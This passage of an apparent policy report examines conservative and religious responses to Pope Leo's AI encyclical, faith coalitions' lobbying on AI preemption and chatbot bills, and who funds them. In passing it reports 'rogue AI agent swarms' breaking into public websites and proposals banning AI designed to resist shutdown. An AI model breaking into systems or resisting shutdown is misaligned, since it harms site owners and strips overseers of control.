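The most common objection from the right was that Leo trusted government too much. He had asked for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". Dan Schneider of the Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, backed Sacks in MRC Free Speech America (2026), citing what he described as the Biden administration's use of its power over social media to censor Americans. The same organisation runs NewsBusters, which had covered the pastors' letter mildly a year earlier. The pastors had asked Trump for an advisory council, while the pope was asking for legal limits on an industry. That difference could explain the colder reception even if conservatives had no prejudice against popes.

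Leo shares some of Sacks's fear. He writes that neither the individual nor the family "should be subsumed by the State" and warns against social control through mass data collection. They disagree about which power is more dangerous now. Leo argues that a few companies already have power over daily life and that only public authority can check them. Sacks, an investor in technology companies, would bear some of the cost if governments followed Leo's advice.

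Jay Richards of the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, praised most of the encyclical in *Pope Leo’s Message in ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026). But he worried about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies help write rules that shut out smaller rivals. He noted that IBM and Microsoft executives had signed the Vatican's 2020 statement calling for new forms of regulation. He wrote that global regulation "would almost surely become a tool of the powerful", and cited the Catholic principle of subsidiarity against it.

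Regulatory capture is a real danger when rules impose costs that large companies can afford but start-ups cannot, as licences and audits often do. It is a weaker objection to a ban on building superintelligence, because the ban would restrict the largest laboratories first.

Market-minded Catholics accepted the pope's aims but disputed his economics. Abbott (2026), in *Markets, mercy, and true prudence*, agreed that the economy exists for people but objected that "good moral ends do not guarantee sound economic means". A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that Leo's remedies could harm the workers and poor people he wants to protect. In defending human dignity, Leo stated that AI systems do not understand what they produce. The Acton Institute, which defends free markets on religious grounds, took comfort from this statement and concluded that AI's ability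 to replace human work is "profoundly limited".

### Outside his competence

Burgum's complaint resembles the one Catholic Republicans made in 2015, when Pope Francis wrote about the climate. It has had less success, partly because Vance had already said publicly that moral leadership on AI was the Church's job. Trump's ambassador to the Holy See, Brian Burch, has also welcomed the Vatican's views on AI.

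Dean Ball, the organising author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now one of its critics, thought the pope had strayed from his competence in a different way, and wanted more religion from him. In Ball's view AI will be a "grand humbling" for humanity, because machines are overtaking people in kinds of thought that people invented, and Leo avoided this by insisting that AI cannot "really" think. The encyclical, he wrote, cast the Church in the "awkward role of the European technocratic regulatory advocate". *The Grand Humbling*, a piece in Letters from Leo that quotes Ball, replies that the pope spends most of the encyclical's 42,000 words on human meaning. Raymond Arroyo, a Fox News contributor and a host on the Catholic network EWTN, complained that the encyclical rarely mentions sin.

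Father Kellerman, a priest interviewed by America Magazine, said the Church exceeds its expertise if it gives technical instructions, but leaves legislators with nothing to work with if it offers only vague principles. He thought Leo had managed this well, for example by asking for age limits on platforms while staying out of the American argument over preemption.

### China

No prominent conservative seems to have called Pope Leo naive about China outright, though he gave critics an obvious opportunity. He condemned a race for more powerful algorithms "driven by the desire to secure geopolitical or commercial dominance" four days after Trump had postponed an executive order on AI for fear of losing ground to China. MRC Free Speech America came closest to saying so, by contrasting Leo's words with Trump's decision.

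Devan Patel, an ally of the pope and a consultant who attended the launch in Rome, argued in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026) that the encyclical offers democracies a moral vocabulary Beijing cannot match. This is a clever way to recommend Leo to people who want America to win the AI race. Patel also wants the United States to lead the world in AI, but he does not say what it should do if restraint at home let China get ahead.

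### Too close to Anthropic, or too gentle with AI

The Vatican invited Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, to speak at the launch while the company was suing the Trump administration. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its model, Claude. Some critics saw the invitation as a sign of papal approval, according to the Associated Press report *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026). Brian Boyd, who handles relations with American religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, compared it to a papal audience with a head of state, which implies no endorsement.

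Conservative Catholic writers mostly disliked the company's presence because they distrust Silicon Valley. First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, by a self-described conservative Catholic who lives in Silicon Valley, imagined "high fives all around" among technologists who had won the Church's embrace. The essay did not mention effective altruism. At the press conference, Olah said that AI models were showing "evidence of introspection". Hitchens (2026), a senior editor of First Things, wished that reading the encyclical had embarrassed Olah into cutting the line.

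Both writers wanted Leo to be harder on AI. The First Things essayist objected most to a sentence saying that artificial imitations of empathy, friendship and even love can be "at times genuinely helpful". He thought this a terrible thing to tell a flock when so many people were being drawn into destructive attachments to chatbots. He blamed the lapse partly on drafters preoccupied with "the progressive left", and listed the sustainability of data centres, the pay of African data workers and digital "colonialism" among their causes. Readers like him would have preferred Leo to say more about companion chatbots and less about colonialism.

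Matthew Walther, who edits the Catholic magazine The Lamp, called AI "unambiguously evil" in The New York Times and said the encyclical was naive for trying to manage it. That puts him closer than Pope Leo to supporting a halt. Yuval Levin, a Jewish conservative at the American Enterprise Institute, objected in The New Atlantis that Leo never quite engages with the technology's command of language and alludes to idolatry without saying what the idol is.

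### What conservative admirers liked

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, welcomed the encyclical within a day. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Pope’s Encyclical*, wrote that the America First movement shares the Vatican's commitment to AI that serves people. He credited the administration with leading on AI oversight and hoped America would remain the global leader in the technology, but did not call for any change in policy.

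Patel was more specific, linking Leo's warnings about children to two bills in Congress and writing that Leo's preference for meaningful work over assistance matches what populists already say. He also wrote that human beings cannot be "reduced to a longtermist calculus", using Leo to argue against longtermism, the philosophy behind much AI safety funding. Richards similarly placed Leo between utopians and "tech doomers" who treat AI as an existential threat that must be stopped.

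In October, the Catholic theologian Charles Camosy argued in the Washington Examiner that transhumanism has a foothold in the industry, but that many people at the AI laboratories share the Church's vision (*Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, Camosy 2026). First Things took a less friendly view of the laboratories, though its article *In Magnifica Humanitas, Leo Defends the Human Person* also read the encyclical favourably and treated AI as secondary to the definition of a human being.

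Conservatives who praise the encyclical do so almost entirely for what it says about dignity, children and work, and for its rejection of transhumanism. They rarely mention the risk of losing control of AI. They agree with the pope about Silicon Valley, and some have cited him to argue against people who warn that AI could cause human extinction.

### Protestants who read the pope

Some evangelicals cite the pope when he supports their case. In their letter to Trump, Moore and Rodriguez cited him, along with Musk and Sam Altman, as a prominent figure who has warned of the danger. Citing him this way does not require accepting papal authority.

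The Protestant magazine Mere Orthodoxy read *Magnifica Humanitas* much more closely, citing its numbered paragraphs. Its reviewer, Matthew Schultz, agreed with Leo that AI companies will impose their own morals on everyone else, but he doubted the remedy. He argued that the engineers come from a secular culture that finds Catholic ethics repellent, and that even a laboratory run by devout Catholics would train its models on mostly secular text. If companies did offer a Christian chatbot, he argued, it would be one option among many, and choosing among them would teach users that faith is a consumer preference. Schultz concluded that Christians should form communities that refuse the most disfiguring uses of technology. His objection does not depend on papal authority, but readers who accept his conclusion would turn to their own churches rather than to Congress.

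Southern Baptist leaders published guidance for ministers two weeks after the encyclical, but they had met in April to work on it, so the guidance doesn't show whether they ignore the pope.

Closeness to Trump very probably helps a messenger with Trump's supporters, but the available cases do not show how much. Johnnie Moore, who worked with Trump, got respectful coverage from Fox News and NewsBusters for a letter that mentioned uncontrollable machines. But he also praised the president and wanted America to win the AI race. Russell Moore, who has criticised Trump for a decade, asked readers to take the warnings of AI executives seriously. The two men wrote more than a year apart and for different readers, so only an experiment that put both men's names on the same text could measure the effect.

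### The same news, different guests

Conservative and general news reports on the encyclical differed less than one might expect. The Associated Press led with Leo's call for "robust regulation" and predicted another conflict with the Trump administration. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Pope Leo urges significant regulation to disarm AI* (2026) also led with regulation, said that Leo's stance could renew tension with Trump, and covered the Anthropic dispute. The Daily Caller News Foundation, also conservative, called the encyclical the most significant document of Leo's papacy.

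The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compared Pope Leo's encyclical to Pope Francis's fight against climate change. Conservatives who disliked that fight may take the comparison as a warning, and the Examiner's report did not make it. *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026), in the Weirton Daily Times, a local West Virginia paper, made a more inviting comparison between Leo's concerns and surveys from Elon University. In one survey, more than half of American adults expected AI to do more harm than good to core human capacities such as empathy and deep thought.

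The differences were sharper in commentary. In her question to Burgum, Bartiromo treated a papal statement on AI as something that needed explaining, and conservative opinion pages published both admirers and critics. These few articles can't represent all coverage, but a Republican who followed the story in these outlets would have learned roughly what the pope said.

### From commentators to parishioners

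Public figures are an unreliable guide to what ordinary churchgoers think. Sacks and Andreessen invest in AI, Burgum promotes data centres, and editors choose essayists who have something unusual to argue. Few churchgoers have views on regulatory capture, and many may not have heard of the encyclical, since even a Catholic vice president had read only parts of it when he was asked about it on the record.

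People who don't read encyclicals learn from politicians and broadcasters how their side regards them. Conservative broadcasters were hostile when Francis wrote about the climate, but the signals were mixed in 2026, when Leo wrote about AI. Trump attacked Leo over Iran but seems not to have commented on the encyclical, and the vice president called it profound. Letters from Leo, which had good reason to look for hostility, found the response on the right "more muted" than some had expected. A Catholic Republican could therefore agree with the pope about AI without feeling that he had changed sides.

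Whether many have done so is unknown. A useful poll would measure whether Catholic Republicans have heard of the encyclical and how far they trust Leo on AI in particular. His general favourability is not a substitute, because someone angry with him about Iran may still agree with him about chatbots.

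## Have religious leaders affected AI legislation?

Religious leaders can influence a law by persuading a few legislators or the staff who write bills, even if they don't change any parishioner's mind. Since June 2025, coalitions of clergy and religious organisations have joined several fights in Congress over AI. They have often been on the winning side, but so have governors, attorneys general and parents' groups, who had more power over the Republicans whose votes mattered.

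### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Senators can pass such a bill by simple majority only if its provisions mainly concern the budget, so Ted Cruz of Texas tied the clause to federal money. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, states would have had to accept the pause to stay eligible for extra broadband funding.

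On 23 June the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, wrote to the party leaders in both chambers. The fourteen signatories included Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, Imam Abdullah Antepli of Duke University and the two heads of Mormon Women for Ethical Government. They asked Congress to remove the moratorium, stop using broadband money as leverage and oppose any later attempt to limit the states' authority.

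Much of the signers' argument was about federalism. They wrote that the Founders wanted Washington to share power with the states, and they called the broadband condition "coercion". A Republican governor could have agreed with most of the letter. The signers also supported a strong federal framework to protect children, workers and the victims of sexual deepfakes, provided it did not replace state laws. They did not mention superintelligence or loss of control.

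The National Association of Evangelicals encouraged its members to write to Congress, giving the more theological reason that people, not machines, bear God's image.

Other religious groups objected to far more than the AI clause. According to The Christian Post's *Catholic bishops, Evangelical Latino group oppose Trump’s Big Beautiful Bill*, Catholic bishops and Latino evangelicals asked senators to reject the entire bill, partly because of its effect on immigrant families. The United Church of Christ Media Justice Ministry, part of one of the most liberal Protestant denominations, also opposed other parts of it. A Republican who wanted the tax cuts could not do what these groups asked, but could grant the Logos & Sofia request by deleting the AI clause.

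On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to delete the clause. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted against his own proposal once it was lost. The outcome had depended on Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the clause, then agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and artists. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that she abandoned the deal less than 24 hours later. According to PBS, Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had kept to it.

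The faith leaders had sent their letter about six days before Blackburn made the deal, so it had not kept her from compromising. Most of the other opponents had also spoken by then. In the final days, the conservative activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators, according to Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Blackburn explained her decision in a speech on the Senate floor, saying that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass laws on technology while the states had succeeded. Her later column, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2025), presented the vote as a victory for children, creators and conservatives. Creators are an important constituency for Blackburn because she represents Nashville's music industry.

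### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again that autumn, hoping to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 24 November, 43 faith leaders asked them not to, in a letter that MacKenzie announced for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*. The coalition Word & Wisdom led the letter, but all except one of the June signatories signed again, and most of the text was the same.

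The new signers included 19 rabbis and Mat Staver, the founder of Liberty Counsel. Staver was probably the most useful addition for reaching Republicans, because his organisation is known for lawsuits against abortion and same-sex marriage and few people could mistake it for a left-wing front. No Catholic bishop or head of a Southern Baptist agency signed, although the bishops had already sent Congress their own principles in June.

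A group of state legislators sent Congress a similar letter the same day. MacKenzie also cited a new poll by the Institute for Family Studies, in which Americans opposed adding preemption to the defence bill by three to one. Michael Toscano, who works at the institute, had signed the faith leaders' letter, so the poll and the letter were not entirely independent signs of opposition. Two days later, House Democrats also objected, complaining that Republicans were reviving, either in the defence bill or by executive action, an idea the Senate had rejected (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025).

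Congress passed the defence bill in December without preemption, but Trump had already signed an executive order against state AI laws on the 11th. A president cannot repeal a state's law, so Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those that could cost a state broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state rules, but not those on child safety.

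That exception is the closest thing to a concession the religious coalitions received, since both their letters put children first among the people they wanted to protect. But Cruz had offered Blackburn a similar exception in June, and many child-safety groups had also argued for one. Trump bypassed Congress on state authority, the coalitions' central demand, less than three weeks after their second letter.

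### The Faith Family Technology Network

Several of these efforts ran through the Faith Family Technology Network. Toscano, a Catholic, runs it with Brad Littlejohn, a Protestant scholar. Chow describes a weekly meeting of policy writers, technologists, academics and religious leaders. Grim (2026), in *Freedom of Religion or Belief (FoRB) in the AI age*, puts the membership at more than 130 experts from Judaism, Christianity, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism.

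Glen Weyl, a researcher at Microsoft, lists himself as the network's co-founder and co-chair in Microsoft's *E. Glen Weyl*. His colleague Ben Olsen sits on the steering committee, and AI and Faith's *AIF Advisors Glen Weyl and Ben Olsen Receive Major Peacebuilders Award* says the weekly meeting grew out of a Microsoft programme for religious communities. Two Microsoft employees therefore helped to lead the network while its members helped to warn Congress about the power of large technology companies.

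According to Chow, members wrote letters against preemption and asked faith leaders to sign them. They also talked privately with the team behind Bannon's *War Room*, and a working group shaped the final text of Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions.

If the network affected the vote on the moratorium, it most plausibly did so through its contact with *War Room*, because the show's audience was calling senators when Blackburn changed her mind. But Chow doesn't say when the conversations happened or what came of them. Bannon also needed little persuading, since he was already a leading critic of AI companies. The network may have given the show's producers arguments or information, a smaller achievement than winning them over. The two groups moved in the same circles. At the National Conservatism conference in September 2025, Toscano spoke on a panel about the family while Bannon denounced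 AI from the main stage, according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*.

Hawley introduced his AI companions bill, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. It would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require chatbots to tell users they are not human. Influence over the bill's text is more plausible than influence over votes, because a senator who already wants a bill has good reason to accept help with its wording. Still, "shaped" could mean anything from adding a definition to changing a few words, and Chow quotes nobody from Hawley's office or Bannon's show confirming the network's role.

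The network has also lobbied the executive branch. In March 2026 it sent a memo to the Religious Liberty Commission, which Trump created. According to Grim's summary, the network warned that AI systems could wrongly remove religious content or reveal people's beliefs to governments, and called for more transparency in how algorithms work. Conservatives who dislike regulating technology may accept this argument more readily than one about corporate power, because they already see online censorship as a threat to believers. The argument has little to do with whether anyone can control more capable AI systems.

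### Would the moratorium have failed anyway?

Religious leaders have very probably affected AI legislation, though others lobbied senators too. Inside Privacy lists 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. These officials stood to lose powers, and they are elected in the same states as the senators they were lobbying. The Associated Press story carried by Cheddar adds the Heritage Foundation and children's safety groups. Encode AI (2025) says it led a coalition of more than 140 organisations with Common Sense Media and two other groups that campaign for young people.

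All of these opponents would have remained opposed even if the faith leaders had stayed silent. But without the Republican governors and attorneys general, Cruz could have described the opposition as a left-wing campaign. He tried to anyway, blaming California's Democratic governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". PBS noted that he did not mention the Republican state officials.

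Evangelical leaders may have helped senators answer that charge. A Republican accused of siding with the left could reply that the National Association of Evangelicals agreed with him, which is how a trusted messenger is supposed to work. A senator already inclined to oppose the moratorium might find that reply useful even if the letter did not change his mind. A senator's aide recalling that the letter had settled an argument in the office would be good evidence of influence.

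The line between religious and secular campaigners is also less clear than these lists suggest. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which called the moratorium a "Trojan horse" in *Senate Must Reject AI Moratorium in Budget Bill* (2025), began in the 1960s as a campaign by clergy against pornography. Christian parents and donors support many conservative child-safety groups. Religion could therefore have contributed more to the result than the open letters did, through people who would call themselves parents or activists rather than religious leaders.

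### Children, deepfakes and weapons in 2026

The National Association of Evangelicals next supported the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves. The group noted in its statement that the Senate had already passed the bill unanimously, so its appeal could only have affected the House. Senators had also passed an earlier version in 2024.

In a letter on 17 April, 20 signatories asked the armed services committees to require a person to approve any target that AI recommends before a weapon strikes it. Axios (2026) called them religious leaders, though they included Weyl, Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute and some professors as well as rabbis and a Catholic monsignor. They objected that the Pentagon's policy is vague and that the defence secretary can change it at any time. Their proposal allowed exceptions for emergencies and for systems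 such as missile defence, where a delay could lead to deaths. According to Axios, the next defence bill could include such rules. Neither Kim nor any other leader of a large evangelical body signed, so this letter was less useful to a Republican worried about his voters than the two letters on preemption.

Religious groups were among many advocates for child safety legislation. Late in 2025, a coalition that included the National Association of Evangelicals asked the House to restrain chatbots. In June 2026, the House overwhelmingly passed a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, which also covered AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several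 senators considered the House package "toothless".

State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose, who writes for a think tank that favours light regulation, thinks many of these bills copy measures that failed with social media, such as age verification. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that companies were lobbying for wording that would exempt some of their main products. Few pastors will notice if a bill's definition of "companion" leaves out the most popular chatbots, so a church campaign can help pass a law that doesn't cover them.

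Secular groups did most of the visible work on state bills about more advanced systems. The Washington Examiner found that Encode AI and the Secure AI Project had spent nearly $50,000 between January and mid-March lobbying in Nebraska for a law requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and manage their risks. In Utah, Encode AI texted voters the results of a poll it had commissioned and gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who introduced a similar bill days later. The two groups also ran a public campaign in Tennessee. The Trump administration tried to stop the bills in all three states. Spending records show who paid for what and when, but not whether a donation changed a legislator's vote, since he may already have agreed with the donor.

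### Do Republicans say that clergy persuaded them?

Hawley himself comes close to preaching about AI. In a speech praised by the Colson Center, an evangelical organisation, he said that Americans would renew or break a covenant in deciding how to govern AI. He also argued that replacing lost wages with a universal basic income would not be enough, because people need meaningful work. The Vatican and Father Michael Baggot have said much the same, but Hawley supported the point with "decades of research" rather than any church's teaching.

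Josh Hawley had been attacking technology companies for years before religious groups organised around AI. Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) lists his bills on copyright, layoffs and collaboration with China, as well as chatbots. Religious leaders who work with him may have helped him to act, but he was probably already on their side.

John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah and a member of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, introduced a bill on children and chatbots with the California Democrat Adam Schiff in June 2026. In the statement quoted in Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), he said that parents deserve confidence in the tools their children use, and did not mention Gerrit W. Gong or any other leader of his church. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who has pressed his legislature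 to restrict AI, has argued that God gave rights to people and not to machines. That argument is religious, but a Republican governor could have made it without hearing a religious leader speak about AI.

John Litzler, director of public policy for the Baptist General Convention of Texas, told Chow that Christians aren't against business but care more about the soul of the country. Religious lobbyists like him tend to meet state legislators in private or testify at hearings that few reporters attend, so their influence would be easy to miss. Politicians also have a reason to cite parents rather than pastors, because parents appeal to voters of every faith and none. Politicians' public silence about clergy is therefore only weak evidence that clergy had no effect.

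### Bills about loss of control

Senator Hawley, whose bill on AI companions the network helped to write, has another bill much closer to the worries of AI safety researchers. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal programme to test advanced AI systems, including for the danger that people lose control of them. In September 2026 the two pressed for a vote, citing "rogue AI agent swarms" that had broken into public websites. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, also describes a bill by the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems.

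Solender credits the new interest in these bills to current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, who publicly warned that their own products could threaten humanity's existence. No large religious coalition seems to have campaigned for either bill. Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez made the clearest religious appeal against uncontrollable machines in their May 2025 letter to Trump, but they asked for an advisory council, not a law.

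Some of the leaders who signed the letters to Congress do worry about superintelligence. Kim and Salguero both signed the joint Jewish and Christian statement of October 2025 that drew a "moral red line" around superintelligence. A month later they signed the letter on the defence bill, which did not mention the subject. Its drafters probably left it out because they wanted 43 people of several faiths to agree on one legislative demand, and a warning about superintelligence would have given some of them a reason not to sign.

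The narrower message suited its purpose, but it leaves religious leaders with little record on loss of control of AI, the question that now divides Republicans. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled in September that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the election, and Trump called the idea that AI could take over the world a "HOAX". Senators who break with them over children's chatbots can cite two years of appeals from churches, but they have much less to cite if they break with them over loss of control.

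State officials have moved faster. On 24 September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework on AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

A federal AI framework that overrides state laws could force religious leaders to choose between regulating advanced AI and opposing preemption. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would regulate AI nationally but override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI. The faith leaders have twice asked Congress to reject preemption in any bill. If a stronger version added independent testing and a power to stop dangerous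 systems but kept the preemption, they would have to oppose it or explain why they accepted preemption this time.

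## Who organises and pays for religious campaigns on AI, and does the money bring the distrust back?

AI safety groups approach clergy partly because many conservatives distrust the effective altruist donors behind earlier warnings about AI. If the same donors pay for the new campaign, critics can tell churchgoers that their pastor is speaking for those donors. The charge fits some organisers much better than others, because they have different donors and some are more open about who those donors are.

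### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, which hosts the evangelical letter to Trump, employs people to work with churches. Brian Boyd, its US faith liaison, is a moral theologian who also consults for The New Atlantis. Will Jones leads its religious engagement. In a short biography for a January 2026 meeting, posted with Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), Jones called religious communities "influential avenues for change" that could help in "building bipartisan momentum". The institute does want clergy for their audiences, as most campaigns do, and critics could quote Jones as proof. But Jones also mentioned religious diversity, and Boyd described his own role as giving congregations information and encouragement.

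Most of the Future of Life Institute's wealth came from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. On its *Finances* page, the institute calls him its largest donor "by far" and says he has no role in its decisions. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile by a conservative watchdog, values his 2021 gift of cryptocurrency at $665.8 million, while Ergin's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI's Shift In Strategy* puts it at $500 million. Cryptocurrency prices move so fast that both figures could be right for different days.

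The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. It did little fundraising that year and covered part of its spending from its endowment. Its accounts don't show how much of this went to religious work. It refuses money from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, though Musk paid for its first research grants.

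The Future of Life Institute has links to effective altruism, but they account for little of its money. The *Future of Life Institute* entry on the EA Forum, the movement's own discussion site, records $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. InfluenceWatch also lists Founders Pledge, which it calls an effective altruist group, as a funder. Open Philanthropy gave less than half a percent of what Buterin gave. Tallinn is also one of the institute's five board members.

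Whether the institute's funding counts as "EA money" therefore depends mostly on how one classifies Buterin. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who maps the funding of AI safety, counts him among the main donors. But according to Ergin, Buterin disagrees with the institute's turn to political campaigning and would rather back open-source defensive technology. He attached no conditions to his gift, so he cannot stop the campaigning. His disagreement makes it hard to portray the clergy as repeating a donor's message, though a critic can still say that they are repeating one written by the institute's staff.

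The institute has been open about some of its religious work. In October 2025 it funded a programme to help pastors, imams and religious teachers discuss AI, run by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and AI and Faith, a network of religious scholars and technologists. The two groups named their funder in the headline of their announcement, *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025). For the first year, they chose non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. They planned discussion guides, short videos and a website listing chances to comment on public policy.

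Independent evangelical churches are a sensible choice because no denomination can issue guidance to them. A pastor who receives one of the guides can easily find out who paid for it, but his discussion group probably won't know unless he tells them.

The Future of Life Institute was less open about the letter that Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent to Trump. It collects signatures for the letter at a web address that contains its name, but the text on the page never mentions the institute. Journalists knew of the connection because the institute had sent them the letter. A pastor who followed a link from a friend could have signed without noticing the institute's involvement. Nothing suggests that Moore or Rodriguez took money for the letter, and its flattery of Trump does not sound like an AI safety researcher's writing. They could easily have added a line at the bottom saying who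 had helped.

### Two groups in Washington

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which announced the November 2025 letter from 43 faith leaders against preemption, has the best-documented tie to effective altruist money. It lists among its supporters Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Omidyar Network and several individuals, including its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3 million over two years to the group as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, according to its *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support*. The Omidyar Network belongs to the founder of eBay, who has given heavily to progressive causes, so a conservative who has never heard of effective altruism could still object to the list.

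A hostile reporter could therefore trace Dustin Moskovitz's money to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which publicised the letter, but would have more trouble linking it to the signatures. A separate coalition, Word & Wisdom, led the letter, and the distrust of Washington among anti-abortion campaigners like Mat Staver did not depend on grants. Americans for Responsible Innovation also says it operates independently of its donors.

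The Alliance for Secure AI has a more conservative public face. Its founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was an early Tea Party organiser, according to *Alliance for Secure AI*, a wiki profile. In 2026 the Alliance set up a coalition for clergy, with Michael Grayston, the pastor from near Austin, as its "founding voice". It invited pastors to a first online meeting on 23 June and offered them a handbook with sermon ideas and an eight-week Bible study called "Creatures at the Threshold". The Alliance's *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*, apparently a draft of the coalition's web page, still has a placeholder for a quotation from The New York Times.

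The draft includes answers to questions a hesitant pastor might ask. They explain that the coalition is not partisan, that he needn't be an expert, that his busy congregation won't have to run another programme, and that joining commits him to nothing. They don't mention who funds the coalition. The Alliance may have no effective altruist donors, but a pastor who joined based on that page could not say so if a deacon asked him.

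### Ninety people in a New Orleans hotel

In January 2026 about 90 people met in New Orleans to agree on principles for AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, had invited many of them. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reported that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The group included church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists, people who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president, and allies of Trump. Nguyen placed the meeting early in the month, while the institute dates it to 26–28 January.

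The organisers deliberately left out the AI industry. Nine years earlier, the institute had written a more optimistic set of principles with company researchers, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed them. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures programme, told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to take over such gatherings through their size and money. Clergy who attended could at least say that no AI company had taken part.

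The institute published the result, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, on 4 March. It has 33 principles, which were written in several workshops and ratified in New Orleans, according to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The principles include an off-switch for powerful systems, a ban on AI designed to resist shutdown, and a conditional ban on developing superintelligence. Other principles are that AI should not replace families, friendships or faith communities, and that no AI system should become a legal person.

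The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, Johnnie Moore, Father Michael Baggot and Rabbi Geoffrey Mitelman, who runs a Jewish organisation for dialogue between religion and science. Ryan Anderson, who also signed, leads the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank with a strong Catholic influence, and few people would suspect him of moving to the left. Faith Matters, a Latter-day Saint group, and Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders signed as organisations. In Rome, Kim and Moore had already endorsed a "red line" around superintelligence.

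Religious participants seem to have had some say in the text. Nguyen reported that 94% of attendees approved even the least popular principle, and the lines on families and faith communities clearly came from religious participants' concerns. But the institute wrote the preamble, and the clause on superintelligence closely follows the statement it had organised in October 2025. The signers also agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles, so any of them could back away from a particular one.

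The institute's list of participants includes effective altruists, but only a very broad definition of the term would cover everyone on it. It has the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, and a grants adviser who had worked with Moskovitz's foundation. Effective Altruism Estonia later endorsed the declaration. The list also has two Heritage Foundation researchers, an official who oversees AI for The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and a manager who researches antisemitism spread through AI at the American Security Foundation, which hosted the Rome summit.

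Joe Allen, who attended, told Nguyen that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement" and that people could only inspire one. The institute was nevertheless spending up to $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Clergy give the institute credibility with religious voters, which it cannot buy as directly as advertisements, and they lose that credibility if people think the institute bought it.

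### What happened to Humans First

The closest thing to a test of exposure involves a political group rather than a church. In March 2026 Humans First, which wanted to build a grassroots movement on AI, held a public meeting in the annexe of St Michael's Church in Manhattan, and about 75 people came. Spitfire News reported that the audience seemed to lean liberal and that all three organisers who spoke had a background in left-wing organising. Allen, by then a senior fellow of the group, sat in a back corner.

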